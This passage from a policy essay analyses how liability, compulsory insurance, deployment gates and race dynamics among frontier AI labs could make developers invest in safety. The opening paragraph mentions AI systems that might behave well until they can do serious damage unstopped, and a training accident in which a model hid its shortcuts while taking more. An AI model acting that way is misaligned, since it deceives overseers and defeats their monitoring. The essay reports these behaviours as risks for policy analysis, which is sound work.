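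So the proposal depends on whether dangerous systems tend to fail in small ways first, and in ways that are hard to patch. Weil gives some reasons to expect this. A system might pursue only its current task, so that getting caught afterwards would not deter it, or it might try to seize resources before it was capable enough to succeed. But a very capable system might behave well until it could do serious damage unstopped. Weil accepts that other policies would have to deal with dangers that give no warning. Google's training accident, in which a model mentioned its shortcuts less while taking more of them, is a small example of how easily a developer can remove the signs of a problem without fixing it.

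### How insurance could price safety in advance

Companies that can't pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have paid. Full cover for the $500 billion company would cost at least $100 billion but protect it from an expected loss of only $5 billion. A government would therefore have to make insurance compulsory.

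If it did, and if an insurer could supply the cover, the company would pay for the risk before any harm occurred. Halving the chance of disaster would cut its premium by $50 billion, so it would be willing to spend $4 billion on doing so. Weil suggests combining this with licensing. A regulator would decide how much cover a model needed, rather than approving or rejecting it, and the developer could deploy the model if it could find and afford that cover.

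But the insurer has to be able to see how careful the company is. Shavell shows that compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care if premiums reflect the precautions a company takes. If they don't, the company takes no care. That is worse than no insurance, because an uninsured company has its own assets to lose.

Insurers therefore need the safety score that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. An insurer that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one may base its premiums on the company's size or compute use. Such a premium works like a flat compute tax, which reduces research but doesn't make A more attractive than C. Trout concedes that AI premiums may be this crude at first, but points out that insurers can also refuse to cover companies that don't follow good practice. For example, insurers who struggle to price the risk of hacking still require customers to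 log in with more than a password.

The amounts are also far too small. A $20 billion policy would let the $500 billion company pay $520 billion after a disaster, raising its share of the risk from 5 to 5.2 per cent. Compulsory insurance could still be worthwhile, but much more because insurers might supervise developers and pay for safety research than because of the extra money for victims.

### When insurers act as regulators

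Insurers have sometimes helped prevent the harms they cover. American car insurers funded an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. In other cases they have made things worse. Some cyber insurers provide lawyers who help customers hide damaging information after an attack, and insurers have coached employers more on avoiding discrimination lawsuits than on avoiding discrimination.

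Trout uses cases like these to work out when insurance is likely to reduce harm. Clear, strict liability helps, because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres. Insurers also try harder to reduce harm when they have a few large policies than when they have many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their customers, do best. An insurer with few competitors has more reason to pay for safety research, because rivals can't use the results to undercut its premiums.

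Trout would therefore require only the leading developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes, with cover of at least $2 billion each. Insurers couldn't exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers only them, since a captive would have little reason to challenge its parent. Trout hopes the industry would respond by forming a mutual. If it didn't, the government would make insurers share the risk in a pool.

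This is a sensible design, but it would leave out extinction, which no commercial insurer can cover. Trout expects precautions against large, survivable accidents to reduce the risk of extinction too, as long as the two risks are related. Weil's punitive damages rest on much the same assumption. Trout also suggests that a government could charge developers premiums for disasters that nobody can insure. These premiums would be a corrective tax, and officials would have to estimate the risk to set them.

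### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to insure, concentrated liability on them, and promised public money for losses above their cover. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to supply the policies. Congress later added a second layer of cover, to which every operator contributes after a serious accident at any plant. The two layers would supply roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount.

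A liability cap makes a risk insurable by leaving losses above the cap with the public. Removing the cap doesn't ensure that the liable company can pay for those losses. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost more than the Tokyo Electric Power Company could pay, and the government had to finance the compensation.

Below the cap, the American pool seems to have been quite a good regulator. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations, and adjusts each premium according to what the inspectors find. These adjustments correlate with the government regulator's findings and with the industry's safety index. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of operation. The main government study had estimated once every 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review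 of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the truth.

This is encouraging evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with very little data. But an inspector can return to the same reactor for decades, while developers replace their models within months. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they hadn't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards, O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

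### What insurers are doing about AI

Few existing insurance policies mention AI. Brokers generally expect ordinary business policies to pay for most of the small harms seen so far, such as bad advice from a chatbot or a breach of copyright, but insurers have started to exclude such harms. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Trout expects a compulsory scheme to speed up the shift towards excluding AI from ordinary policies and selling cover for it separately. Separate policies would at least give AI risks a visible price.

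Catastrophes are mostly uninsured already. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount. Probably none would offer more than $500 million. For now, insurers mainly protect themselves by declining the risk, which does nothing to make developers more careful.

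### Combining rules with liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each policy costs to run. The case for liability is stronger when companies know more than officials, and the case for regulation is stronger when companies can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued.

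In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), an early version of another 1984 article, Shavell works out when to use both liability and regulation. In his model, each company knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows how the possible harms are distributed across companies, but not which company poses which risk, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

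A made-up example shows how the answer changes with the companies' assets. Three companies could cause $50 billion, $200 billion and $2 trillion of harm respectively, and each has a 2 per cent chance of an accident. Basic precautions cost $1 billion and reduce the chance to 1 per cent. Thorough precautions cost $4 billion and reduce it to 0.5 per cent. Victims sue successfully in 40 per cent of cases. The table gives the cost of precautions plus expected harm, in billions of dollars.

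| Policy | Each company has $2 trillion | Each company has $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 19 | 26 |
| Thorough precautions required | 23.25 | 23.25 |
| Basic precautions required, plus liability | 18.5 | 25.5 |

When the companies are rich, combining the rule with liability is best. The rule makes the middle company take basic precautions, and the threat of damages leads the most dangerous one to go further. When they have only $500 billion each, the most dangerous company has too little to lose and does no more than the rule requires. The regulator should then require thorough precautions from everyone, and liability adds nothing. Shavell proves that this pattern holds generally in the model. Liability alone is best only if companies can always pay and victims always sue.

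The worst AI disasters clearly fall under Shavell's case of companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause, and most smaller accidents under his case of companies that can pay. But Shavell assumes that the regulator knows which precautions work, and nobody yet knows that for hidden goals in AI systems. A rule also doesn't make companies pay for the harm that remains after they comply, so they may still take on too many dangerous projects.

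João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper. In their model, nobody knows in advance how much harm a new algorithm will do to outsiders. Neither official approval nor compulsory testing is enough to produce the best outcome. Combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to it if the tests are cheap, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they do.

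Testing can help by preventing some of the harm that developers couldn't pay for. Suppose the $500 billion company also has a 10 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm, which it could pay. Its total expected harm is $120 billion and it expects to pay $25 billion, or 21 per cent. If a test stops 90 per cent of the $10 trillion disasters, the expected harm falls to $30 billion and the company expects to pay $20.5 billion, or 68 per cent, just above the two-thirds share at which the developer in the three-project example switches to A. If the test stops only half of the disasters, the share is 32 per cent and the developer stays with C. Liability for ordinary accidents can therefore do much to steer developers' choices, but only once a fairly reliable test prevents most of the catastrophes.

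### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the assumption behind Weil's proposal by planting serious flaws in some models, letting those models work in a realistic but sealed environment, and recording how often each flaw caused a small accident before a large one. One team would then prevent the small accidents as cheaply as it could, and another would check whether the serious flaws remained. If small accidents were common and cheap fixes usually weakened the underlying flaws, punitive damages could cover much of the uninsurable risk. If the flaws survived, legislators would do better to rely on deployment gates for those dangers.

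The case for insurance depends on whether insurers can price a developer's safety and not just its size. To test this, several insurers could inspect the same developers and quote premiums without seeing one another's quotes. If they can price safety, their premiums should roughly agree, predict later accidents, and fall when a developer adopts a safer method without shrinking its business. Requiring each leading developer to carry a $2 billion policy would start to produce this evidence. If insurers charged 10 per cent of the coverage, each developer would pay about $200 million a year.

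## Whether competition cancels the incentive

A developer might neglect safety research if getting ahead of its rivals were worth more, even if officials could measure safety accurately and developers paid in full for the harm they caused. Arbel favours tax credits and Weil favours liability, but both mainly want to change what developers research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

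In the three-project example, a tax of 0.5 per unit of capability and a subsidy of 1 per unit of safety make the developer's gain from each project equal to its value to society. Now suppose each unit of capability also improves the developer's chance of leading the market, an improvement worth *w* to the developer. Its rivals lose whatever it gains, so the project's value to society doesn't change.

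| Project, with the correct tax and subsidy | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspection tool | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B: better training feedback | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| C: larger training run | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Once *w* exceeds 0.5, the developer prefers C again. A tax of 0.5 + *w* would correct this, so the instruments can still work in principle under competition. But a tax that covers only the public harm would be too low, and to set a higher one, officials would have to know what a lead is worth.

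### What a lab gains from a month's lead

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs racing from AI that can do all machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, devotes 5 per cent to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, half the industry's value goes to a single winner and the labs split the other half equally. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level.

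A lab that delays by a month loses 0.25 per cent of its expected value because it has to wait for its money, and another 2.5 per cent because its rivals become more likely to win. In return, the risk falls. Let *V* be the fall in total risk if all three labs delay by a month. (This adds up monthly rates of risk, so it differs slightly from a change in probability.) One lab acting alone achieves only a third of that, so the conditions for accepting the delay are:

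- one lab deciding alone: *V* ÷ 3 ≥ 2.75 per cent, so *V* must be at least 8.25 per cent
- all labs under a common rule: *V* ≥ 0.25 per cent, since nobody loses ground to a rival

The common rule therefore requires only a thirty-third of the benefit to justify a delay. It maximises the labs' joint profits and ignores everyone else's losses, so even purely selfish labs would be better off slowing down together.

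| Situation in Gan's main case | Compute for capability research | Months to cross the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab also bears its rivals' losses from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

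The prize's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91 per cent of the gap if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if each lab already bears its rivals' losses. The average of the two is 65 per cent. Each cause magnifies the other, because a lab that bears a third of the risk gives three times as much weight to any gain from speed. When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent, and the labs' failure to count one another's losses matters more than the prize.

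### What better safety research achieves during a race

If a government makes every lab use 25 per cent of its compute for safety, the racing labs put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

The labs probably react too strongly here. They leave no compute for customers, because the model doesn't count customers' payments among a lab's gains. A real company would find it hard to give up that income. In another of Gan's tests, safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive. If the labs kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66. Across several such tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement.

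On these figures, competition reduces the benefit of rewarding safety but doesn't cancel it. The stronger argument for a speed limit is that it achieves much more than rewarding safety does.

The White House accord, which provides for audits but no speed limit, could likewise reduce risk by making labs do more or better safety work. But a lab would gain as much as before from a month's lead, so Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race.

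Openness would slow capability research without anyone setting a limit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring forward the whole industry's arrival and raise the shared risk in the same proportion, so a lab deciding alone would apply the common rule's threshold of 0.25 per cent. This result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. A lab that publishes late gets a head start, and one that keeps some of its research private has a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out foreign companies, which could read the findings too.

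### Which results depend on the scenario

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies are assumptions from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their compute to capability research, then chooses how strongly the prize depends on speed to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to depend on speed to explain an assumed pace, not how fast real companies race.

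The 69-month result depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. Gan sets that amount using the same group's guess that a good regulatory regime could cut the 75 per cent risk to 40 per cent. If the researchers learned nothing, delay would only add risk, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow, audits alone leave the gain from a lead unchanged, and full openness removes that gain. These conclusions follow from the model's structure rather than from particular numbers, as long as delay reduces risk, and reduces it by more when labs are moving faster. Racing is also still faster than the common rule if the race takes 36 months instead of 18, because the rule would then extend it to 84. Someone who thinks the danger is small has more reason to doubt the explanation. Surveys of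 AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, and below about 11.8 per cent the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because impatience and shared risk alone would make the labs go faster than assumed.

### When companies can respond to one another

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and stick to it, but real companies watch their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, at a rate neither company controls. There is no risk while the leading company's capability stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

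Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits, *β* the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. If the monthly risk is the same however far capability has outrun safety, two thresholds decide what happens:

- lower threshold = (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)
- upper threshold = (1 − *g*) × *α*

With made-up values of 2 per cent a month for *α*, 1 per cent for *β* and one half for *g*, the companies can't sustain a safe pace if the monthly risk is below 0.5 per cent. If it is above 1 per cent, they can, and all-out racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible. Both companies would prefer the safe pace, and each can hold the other to it by threatening to race forever if the other breaks away.

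Faster safety progress makes restraint easier in this model. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, so two companies facing a monthly risk of 0.4 per cent could now hold back. This is probably the best theoretical support for the view that changing the direction of research can be enough. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up. Lower thresholds make restraint possible, but the companies may still race if each expects the other to.

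Secrecy weakens the threat, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In the original example, with a discount rate of 3 per cent a month and a risk of 0.75 per cent, the companies can sustain a safe pace if each sees the other's progress within about 27 months. If the risk is 0.55 per cent, the limit falls to about 4 months.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore expect outside evaluators with access to internal models to make restraint easier, as long as rivals learn what the evaluators see. Audits can't help in this way in Gan's model, because no lab can react to what it learns. They may not help under the accord either, because the companies don't have to publish the results.

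### One company slowing down alone

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies race, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and AI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would hurt companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

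In Jensen and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but in a market with few companies it may also make AI safer. A compute tax could therefore make AI less safe in such a market, because it leaves each company with fewer resources.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors will slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. When one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds every lab. With three labs, rivals respond to a slight slowdown only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab is sure to keep. In the main case it is worth exactly three times as much, so a small step might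 get no response.

Anthropic has tried slowing down on a small scale. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

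Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimate covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, that could be worth more than the extra days.

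Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay complete automation by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this isn't an independent check. They also point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two.

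OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic had made a similar point in June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company thought a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could show that they had slowed. Labs would need to show this because a company that secretly speeds up while the others obey a common limit still improves its chance of winning.

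### Making speed itself more expensive

Supporters of liability can fairly reply that a charge for risk also falls on speed. Gan's own figures support them. When each lab bears the losses that its research imposes on its rivals, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent, even though the prize stays the same size.

Making the labs bear the harm to the public as well would slow them further. Suppose each lab is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost everybody else $10 trillion. Under an extension of Gan's formula, a lab that had to bear all these losses would accept a month's delay once *V* reached about 0.36 per cent, close to the common rule's 0.25 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then be between 6 and 12 per cent.

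Ordinary damages can't achieve this, because a lab would have nothing left to pay them with. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a catastrophe that would ruin the winner and the loser alike has no effect on any competitor's decision about whether to move first.

The labs would therefore have to pay before the catastrophe, through compulsory insurance, a corrective tax or the punitive damages that Weil proposes. Even at a 6 to 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, the expected harm to the public is $600 billion to $1.2 trillion. Each lab's share would be $200 billion to $400 billion, which is most of what some of them could pay and far more than insurers now offer to cover. A charge on speed alone could be cheaper. At the common rule's pace, charging a lab about $13 billion for each month it arrived early would remove its reason to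 hurry, and a lab that kept to the pace would pay nothing. But officials would have to choose the pace and measure each lab's progress.

If every company must pass a deployment gate before using a new system, safety research becomes a way to win the race. In Gan's main case, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75 per cent of a lab's value, so a lab worth $500 billion would pay up to almost $14 billion for research that got it through the gate a month earlier. The AI Futures Project similarly expects a risk ceiling to give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient.

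However, a lab would spend just as much to get an unsafe model approved a month earlier. Competition strengthens both the incentive to do safety research and the incentive to fool the assessor, which makes an accurate safety score more important. The gate also has to cover internal use, or a company can build its lead before applying. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable with today's methods. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap slows a company even if it has deceived its assessors about safety.

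### Rivals in other countries

An American rule can't bind Chinese companies that don't need access to the American market. The common rule in Gan's model adds 51 months to the race, but Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the rule can delay progress by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 per cent. This is about 40 per cent of the reduction from the unlimited rule, which is still a large benefit for a country acting alone.

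The lead may also last longer than a simple comparison suggests, since Chinese companies rely on American advances and would slow down too. The AI Futures Project suggests first setting a risk ceiling at a level the United States could achieve alone. The government could tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

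Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they appear. If so, a country could slow down out of self-interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind.

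Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, restraint would depend partly on how quickly each country could detect that the other had broken away. Devices that check how data centres use their chips could speed up detection, which is a reason to develop them before there is a treaty to enforce.
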